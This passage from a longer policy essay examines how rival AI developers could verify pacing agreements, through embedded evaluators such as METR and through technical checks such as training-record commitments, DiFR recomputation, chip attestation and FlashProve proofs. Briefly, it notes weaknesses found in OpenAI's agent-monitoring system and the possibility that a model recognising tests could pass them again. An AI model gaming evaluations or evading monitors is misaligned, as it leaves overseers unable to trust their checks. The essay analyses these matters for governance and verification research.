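| Payment | METR takes no cash from AI companies | No cash, but free use of models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
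| Redactions | Any private information about the company concerned | Narrow redactions; no veto | Confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about limits | METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected theirs |
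| Disagreements | A company could leave silently | Anthropic decides on redactions; METR can criticise them | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

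Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, but Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to Anthropic's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

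OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

The critics have a strong case, and the limits matter even more to a competitor than to the public. An evaluator who studies one named training run can check whether OpenAI described that run correctly, but has little chance of noticing another run that OpenAI didn't mention. Staff messages are one place where an evaluator might come across an unmentioned run by accident. Transluce's publication rule causes a similar problem. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal models, and a rival can already test the released ones for itself.

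### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR looked much more deeply into a single company, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

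The evaluators' main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. They compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
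| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for uncertainty about how to analyse the scores, and most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The overall judgement also drew on evidence that METR couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement.

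METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average.

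The figures of 12 and 2 could both be right. Better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress without more compute. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, called the estimate very uncertain. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

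The ranges in the table are a problem for B. Suppose Anthropic had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times its earlier rate. The main estimate of 1.9 suggests a breach, but the interval begins at 1.5, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. Even after eleven weeks inside the company, the evaluators could not have told B with much confidence that Anthropic had broken its promise.

### The disagreement over Anthropic's August report

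METR's access was useful on a smaller point. Anthropic told the public in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

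METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, the same day as the larger assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further, concluding from the larger assessment that Anthropic had now crossed its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had written in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

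Whether the figure is 1.97 or 2 can determine which of A's promises apply, even though the difference hardly matters for safety. Without an evaluator who had read the private version, B would have known only that Anthropic put the figure below two.

### Why the redactions matter to a rival

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

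Anthropic's reason is believable. If METR had reported that a change to training halved the compute Anthropic needed, the report would have been excellent evidence of how fast the company was moving, but OpenAI would also have learned where to look for the same improvement. Publishing it might have sped up the whole field, which is the opposite of what pacing is for. Companies often especially want to hide the evidence that is most likely to persuade a rival, and this trade-off has prevented many arms control agreements.

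Evaluators with deeper access may be able to publish less of their evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, although it could have redacted anything. In the larger assessment, METR saw far more sensitive material and could publish much less of its evidence.

Without the evidence, B has to decide how far to trust the evaluator's verdict. Suppose B is 60 percent confident that A is pacing, and METR reports that it is. If B thinks METR would be right 90 percent of the time, whether A was pacing or racing, its confidence rises to 93 percent. If B puts METR's accuracy at only 60 percent, its confidence rises to 69 percent, still below the 75 percent it needs in the assurance game. To reach 75 percent, B would have to believe that METR was right at least two-thirds of the time. B could judge METR's accuracy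 much better if it saw how METR reached its verdict.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The lack of a finding may matter more to B than anything Anthropic redacted. A pacing agreement might well require companies to move compute from capabilities to safety, and B would then need to know how Anthropic divides its compute.

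### The case against METR as a check

In September, four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

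METR is also small, with about 35 employees. Going by the rough staff count behind July's signature percentages, Anthropic has around 5,000 employees, or more than 800 for each of the six embedded evaluators.

Gyges also questioned METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free access to their models, and that access could be worth millions of dollars. It has also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the money was meant for METR from the start but admitted being unable to prove it.

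The objection most relevant to B is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, which gives METR's staff a reason to avoid serious conflict with the company.

METR's record answers part of the criticism, because it suggests that METR is not thoroughly captured. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, though later evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low. It also published its original review beside an updated one and told readers to use the original. In November, it disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold and put the redactions at the top of its assessment.

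But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Publicly saying that a risk report is poorly argued is also much less damaging to Anthropic than telling OpenAI that Anthropic has broken a pacing agreement. METR has not yet had to make a disclosure like that, so its record is only modest evidence that it would.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even a perfectly independent auditor would face this difficulty. The problem is less severe for some pacing promises, since an auditor can check something definite, such as a limit on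 compute or a start date for training.

### Resident bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the daily work quite well. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks year-round. Like evaluators inside AI companies, these examiners read internal records, talk to staff and get to know the organisation far better than a visitor could.

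Their powers are very different. By law, a US bank examiner can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The regulator can fine the bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, and they can't make the examiners leave. A senior examiner generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

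METR can ask questions and publish what its contract allows, but unlike a bank examiner, it cannot insist on going back to check a company's fixes. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's AI agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

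Even legal powers don't guarantee tough supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its work. He found that its supervisors often deferred too much to the banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important information out of its reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs.

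AI evaluators face similar pressures. One member of METR's team for the acceleration assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, then received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's agreements provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These safeguards help, but so few people can do this work that evaluators and developers will keep trying to hire the same ones.

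The banking comparison has a bigger weakness for B. US regulators grade each bank's soundness but keep the grades confidential. Rival banks don't need to see them, because they can rely on the regulator to enforce the rules on everyone. AI companies have no such regulator. Unless a law creates one, an evaluator inside A can't make A comply, so it has to persuade B that A is complying.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

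Embedded evaluators depend heavily on employees who tell them where to look. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

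In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called these a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details, so outsiders can't judge whose account is right.

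The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In the earlier example of 200 people who knew about a violation, the chance that at least one would tell an outsider was 18 percent a month. If fear halved each person's chance of telling, the monthly chance that at least one would tell would fall to about 10 percent.

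Clearer rules could help both sides, since an employee on an approved list knows that OpenAI permits the conversation. But under the November terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. B would then know roughly where the gap in Apollo's findings was.

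### What a rival learns

The public mostly wants to know how dangerous A's models are and how quickly they are improving. METR's work is useful for that, because legislators can act on the finding that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast without knowing which algorithms are responsible. B wants to know whether A is keeping to their agreement, and the evaluators' reports so far contain very little information about that.

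The November assessment may even have given B the wrong kind of information. B learned that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace and that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Both findings concern a rival's strength, and in *Racing to the Precipice* such information can tempt a company to cut its own precautions. B didn't learn how Anthropic divides its compute, which might have shown whether Anthropic was holding back.

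B can learn more from a redacted report than the public can, because its researchers can compare METR's figures with their own company's and make a fair guess at what the missing passages contain. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other had kept to an agreed limit. For METR to do this, both companies would have to let it carry out the same check and agree in advance on what it could tell each about the other. It is currently examining different things, the speed of research at Anthropic and misbehaviour in a training run at OpenAI.

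An evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and invested more in security. It limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames such as "playful-panda".

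B might get round some of the redactions by nominating a reader whom A also accepts. The reader would see METR's unredacted report and tell B only whether the evidence supported its conclusion. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a competitor has little reason to trust a committee that belongs to the organisation under review. If the nominee's review raised B's estimate of METR's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, a favourable verdict from METR would raise B's confidence in A to 86 percent instead of 69, and B would pace.

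## Technical proof without disclosing secrets

A reader both companies accept could still leak what they read, but software can sometimes do the checking instead. It examines company A's weights, data or code where company B can't see them, and gives B only a short answer, such as whether a job matched A's description of it. B still has to trust the software and the machine it runs on, although some methods require little trust in anything except mathematics.

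### Committing to training records

Most of these methods use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can practically find a second file with the same hash. Suppose A sends B the hash of a file in March and shows the file to a verifier in July. The verifier can recalculate the hash and confirm that A hasn't altered the file since March, even though B has never seen the file. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Before calculating the hash, A adds random characters to the file so that B can't work out the contents by testing guesses.

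Yonadav Shavit applied commitments to AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's proposal, AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are holding. The company keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints). Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the company for the record of the training run that produced those weights. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards so a company can't build up a secret supply.

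To check a record, the verifier repeats part of the training. Suppose A commits to 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. The verifier picks ten at random, continues the training from each with the declared code and data, and compares the results with A's next checkpoints. This uses about 1 percent as much compute as the original run. A also has to store the checkpoints, which would take at least 2 petabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

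A company might still invent a record that passes these checks but doesn't describe how it really trained the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes methods for detecting such records. They rely on the fact that a model tends to predict text slightly better just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data that A says it just used, A probably didn't use that data. In experiments with small language models, the methods caught all the previously published attacks against records of this kind. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

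### Rerunning a model that gives different answers

Even without cheating, two computers can get different results from the same model because they round numbers. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down each time and gets 100. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101. AI chips change the order of their additions depending on, for example, how many customers they are serving. The resulting rounding differences can change one word of a reply, which can then change the rest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, although it always chose the word it calculated to be most likely.

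Models also usually choose their words partly at random. The software gives every possible next token a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If A and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, and an honest A's results should differ from the verifier's only because of rounding.

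Suppose A's chips give "cat" a score of 5.00 and "dog" a score of 4.90, and the random numbers added to them are 0.30 and 0.45. "Dog" wins by 5.35 to 5.30. The verifier's chips round differently and give scores of 5.03 and 4.87, so "cat" wins by 5.33 to 5.32. DiFR records a gap of only 0.01 between the verifier's choice and A's. If A had secretly used another model that chose "fish", and "fish" had a total of 1.20 on the verifier's chips, the gap would be 4.13. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines it knows are running the model as declared.

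Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens typically matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's short-term memory, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method was less reliable on the largest model when the honest machines used different types of chip. In that case, its standard version missed a small change in how randomly the model chose words, though it detected the change when both sides used the same hardware.

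The method requires almost no extra work from A, because the model's words are the evidence. The verifier's work is also faster than A's, because a chip can often process a finished reply three to five times as fast as it could write one. But the verifier needs A's weights, so it has to do this work somewhere A trusts. DiFR is also designed for models in use. Checking a long training run would require a separate tolerance for the rounding errors that build up during it.

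Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares compressed summaries of a model's internal activity. It can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But A could produce a reply some other way and then calculate the right summaries for it, so this version doesn't prove that the model generated the reply.

### What a chip can attest

A chip can provide evidence without giving the verifier a copy of the model. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it is loading and signs the hash with its key. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of software it has already examined. This process, called attestation, can show that nobody has tampered with the code running on an AI chip, as the research organisation FAR.AI explains on its page for the *AViD Workshop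 2026*.

Many modern processors and some AI chips already have the necessary features. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using them to protect customers' data, which stays encrypted except inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. A pacing agreement could use the same features to show that A's chips run a program that logs every job. Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because they can observe the most. But even if A's system software works as claimed, the verifier still has to work out what each job was for, and A might disguise it.

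B also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) points out that attestation depends on the manufacturer's master keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as its timing. Song adds that attestation ties a scheme to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Even if it did cover TPUs, Google would be vouching for itself, because it designs the TPUs on which it trains its models.

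### Watching the cables and the power supply

A verifier can instead attach devices to the outside of a data centre's machines. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, and a power meter records how hard the machines are working.

Training usually sends far more data over the network than serving customers does. In a simple form of training, each group of chips works on part of the data, and the groups then exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. A group that serves customers mostly sends and receives text. At 100,000 tokens a second and four bytes per token, that text amounts to 0.4 megabytes a second. Sending one set of corrections at that rate would take nearly six days. A limit on traffic between groups could therefore allow serving while making this kind of training impractically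 slow.

Power use can also differ between training and serving. During training, it often dips at regular intervals, when chips wait for each other, whereas during serving it tends to follow customer demand. Power readings also help with compute accounting. If they suggest that a data centre performed about 10²⁶ operations in a month, but the declared jobs add up to only 9 × 10²⁵, A has to explain the difference.

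These signals are only clues, because some training methods need far less communication, and when a model generates answers for reinforcement learning, the traffic can look much like ordinary serving. A company could also deliberately make one activity resemble the other. Baker and colleagues like taps and sensors because engineers could add some versions to existing chips. But they say researchers still need to find or design suitable devices and predict how much power an honestly reported job should use.

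### Cryptographic proofs of inference

On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, and B can check it without a trusted chip or inspector.

FlashProve works roughly as follows:

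1. A publishes a commitment to its model's weights.
2. A runs the model on a prompt and keeps the intermediate numbers.
3. A converts the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct, and commits to the numbers in them.
4. A computer calculates random test points from A's commitments, so A can't choose its numbers to suit the tests.
5. A publishes the results of the tests, with extra random numbers mixed in to hide the originals. B's computer checks them.

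A few tests can check billions of calculations because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose the correct numbers define one polynomial of degree one million and A's false numbers define another. If there are 2⁶⁴ possible test points, a test at a random point will miss the difference only about once in 18 trillion tries. The real system is much more complicated, but it also encodes numbers as polynomials so that a small lie affects nearly every possible test.

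Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights took about 39 minutes and was enough for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip then produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) states that the one previous system to prove this model's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's average rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

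Proving a reply would take 72 times the normal GPU time, so it would be impractical for A to prove every one. But if A proved one reply in 1,000, its total GPU time would rise by only about 7 percent. B would have to choose those replies after A had sent them, so that A couldn't use the right model only for the replies it had to prove.

Two other systems from November make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies but doesn't fully hide the weights. Song checks random samples of the calculation the company's chips actually performed.

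| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Three Qwen models with about 30 billion | Full set of checks on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion |
| Cost of a proof | 72–94 times normal GPU time | 41–50 times the time to run its version of the model | 450 seconds of GPU time |
| What it covers | By default, one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | Every token, including random choices | A sample of the calculations and tokens |
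| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB |

Solberg puts Sable's cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million. Each proof leaks a little information about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so for now Sable suits open models or auditors whom the company trusts. FlashProve hides the weights but checks less. By default it proves only that the last token is the model's top choice, and it doesn't check random choices.

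A more basic limitation of both FlashProve and Sable is that they prove a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic gives varying results. FlashProve's version chose a different top token from the standard model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Sable's version did so at about 14 percent of positions, although its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A would have to serve customers the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the model they use.

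Song avoids this by allowing for rounding errors, but this weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation for every reply and always pass. Limiting the skipped share to a tenth of the calculation would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many.

Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove FlashProve's main security properties. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic cautions that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code might not match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand.

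A system like FlashProve would be most useful to B alongside an evaluator. METR could test a model, publish the hash of the model's commitment and report that it passed test X. B could then open an ordinary customer account, ask A for proofs, and confirm that it was talking to the model METR had tested. The proof wouldn't cover a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests. It would also show only that somebody did the calculation, not which chips did it or what else those chips were doing, so A could prove every reply it sold while training a larger model elsewhere.

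### One claim through a whole system

To learn what A's other chips are doing, B needs several methods at once. Suppose A claims that throughout June, the 100,000 chips in one data centre did nothing except run the model that passed test X. The companies could check this as follows:

1. **Declare.** At the end of each day A lists its jobs, with the model, inputs, outputs, random seed and chips for each. By the end of June it has listed 100,000 jobs of equal size.
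2. **Commit.** A sends B one hash a day covering all that day's records.
3. **Record.** A device that both companies have inspected sits on the network cables throughout the month and saves hashes of the traffic. A's records have to match them, which makes it hard to invent a harmless job afterwards.
4. **Choose.** A and B each commit to a secret random number and then reveal it. A program combines the two to pick 300 jobs, so neither company can control or predict the choice.
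5. **Recompute.** A sends the encrypted weights and records for those jobs to a sealed facility that both companies have inspected. Its machines rerun the jobs, compare the results using DiFR, and erase everything.
6. **Report.** B learns only how many jobs failed.

If 1 percent of the declared jobs are false, each random check has a 99 percent chance of picking a true one. The chance that all 300 checks pick true jobs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false job.

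| Share of jobs that are false | Chance of catching at least one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.999% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of jobs hardly matters. The same 300 checks would work about as well if A had declared ten million.

Sampling is best at catching large violations, which are the ones B should fear most. At the speed assumed earlier, this data centre performs about 10²⁶ operations a month. A hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations would take up a tenth of the jobs, and 29 checks would probably expose it. Repeating 300 of the 100,000 jobs takes only 0.3 percent of the compute, which 300 similar chips could supply in a month. Because a chip can process finished replies faster than it can write them, 60 to 100 chips might be enough.

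The 95 percent figure assumes that a false job always fails when the facility reruns it. If the facility noticed only 80 percent of the false jobs it checked, the figure would fall to 91 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem. Karvonen and colleagues measured DiFR's accuracy at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If each honest job had a 1 percent chance of failing, 300 checks would produce three failures on average, and A would have a 95 percent chance of at least one failure even if it were honest. The facility would need much stronger evidence before failing a job, which it could get by comparing more tokens from each one.

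Even if all 300 jobs pass, A could be using undeclared chips elsewhere. The check may also miss jobs inside the known data centre, because a job that sends nothing along the monitored cables leaves no traffic to compare. Power meters could help to find such jobs.

The checks also don't show that the model is safe. They can confirm that A ran the model that passed test X, and the sealed facility could repeat the test, but a model that recognises tests could pass again.

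### How close the designs are to working

Baker and colleagues combine these technical methods with information from people. Their design has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Reveal the most about what chips are doing | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
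| Network taps | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to do the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and familiar | People may lie successfully |
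| National intelligence | May not need the other side's cooperation | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined party could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Their design covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it is less suited to small hidden projects.

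*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, mainly proposes putting simple, specialised verification hardware in each data centre and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre would analyse confidential evidence and release only the conclusions, much like the sealed facility above.

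Harack and colleagues judged that countries couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing with the tools of 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. They answered only "maybe" on whether five years would be enough for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and efficient training spread across many small data centres. Their conclusion is therefore more reliable than a best-case forecast, but it is still a judgement about systems that nobody had built.

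Five years is a long time for A and B, which expected their race to last about ten months in one case of the monthly model and three in the other. Simpler checks could start sooner, but B would have to accept larger gaps in them.

### The sceptics' case

The strongest reason for doubt is that A owns the machines. Much of today's attestation is meant to protect a cloud customer's data from other users and from the cloud company's own software. In a pacing agreement, attestation has to guard against the machines' owner, which can take chips apart in private and employs some of the world's best engineers. In 2025 academic researchers used cheap equipment and physical access to extract attestation keys from widely used server processors. A company with such a key could sign a false statement that looked exactly like a true one.

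Inspecting the hardware is difficult too. B has to trust that the device in A's data centre is the one it examined, and that nobody changed the design during manufacture. Baker and colleagues describe checking a finished chip against its published design as an open problem. A, in turn, worries that the device might be used to steal its models. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without proper limits could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power in a few hands.

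A partial answer is that B doesn't need an unbreakable system. In the monthly model, B needed only a 59 percent chance of detection, even when a decisive lead was at stake. But that figure was based on A taking the same risk every month. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the hardware is secure and a 40 percent chance that A has found a way to defeat it completely. The average chance of detection is 60 percent, just above what B needed in the model, but A knows whether it has defeated the hardware and will cheat only if it has, when its chance of being caught is zero. B would therefore want at least two layers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as taps from one supplier and power meters from another.

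The immaturity of these methods is easier to fix than ownership, but it is a problem now. The largest model in the FlashProve tests was an open one working on short texts, and the models in the DiFR tests had at most 30 billion parameters. A frontier developer runs much larger systems on several kinds of chip and changes its software constantly, so a method that works well in a paper could fail often in ordinary use.

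### The 2026 pilots

Two organisations are trying to find out how well the methods work on real equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes both projects. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis, tap design, and ways to prove that a machine has erased its memory.

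Lucid Computing, a startup, is concentrating on whether its verification equipment can withstand attacks. It has fitted the equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team of experts is trying to defeat it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is sensible because Lucid would otherwise have a reason to choose tests that its equipment could pass.

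Amodo describes both projects as work in progress and gives no results. Both are also small, since a rack of H200s typically holds a few dozen chips and A's data centre in the example has 100,000. But a rack is big enough to measure how often an honest job fails recomputation, which A and B would need to know before they could agree on what counts as a failed check.

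## From a failed check to a consequence: institutions, law and those who stay out

A failed check deters company A only if failing would hurt A. In the monthly model the harm was automatic, because both companies raced from the month after a breach was discovered. In practice somebody has to receive the verifier's finding, accept it and act on it. A's rivals may prefer to do nothing, since ending the agreement would hurt them too.

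Suppose a verifier catches 90 percent of breaches each month, but only half of its findings lead to a consequence. A company that cheats then has a 45 percent chance of facing one, below the 59 percent needed to deter it when a decisive lead is at stake. Perfect detection would raise that chance only to 50 percent. If two-thirds of findings led to consequences, it would rise to 60 percent without any improvement in detection.

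A heavier penalty can also deter cheating when better detection alone can't. When the prize was a decisive lead and the race was short, a company gained 16 by cheating and lost only 7 if caught, so no detection rate was high enough. A further penalty worth 13 would raise the total loss to 20, and an 80 percent chance of detection would then be enough. But a company that has just won the race may not care what its former partners think, so the penalty probably has to come from a government.

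### One breach, from alarm to appeal

Suppose five developers, including A and B, agree that none of them will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train any one model between January and June. On 4 May the verifier finds that a run at A has used 1.3 × 10²⁶. A replies that the excess consists of repeated calculations, which the agreement doesn't count.

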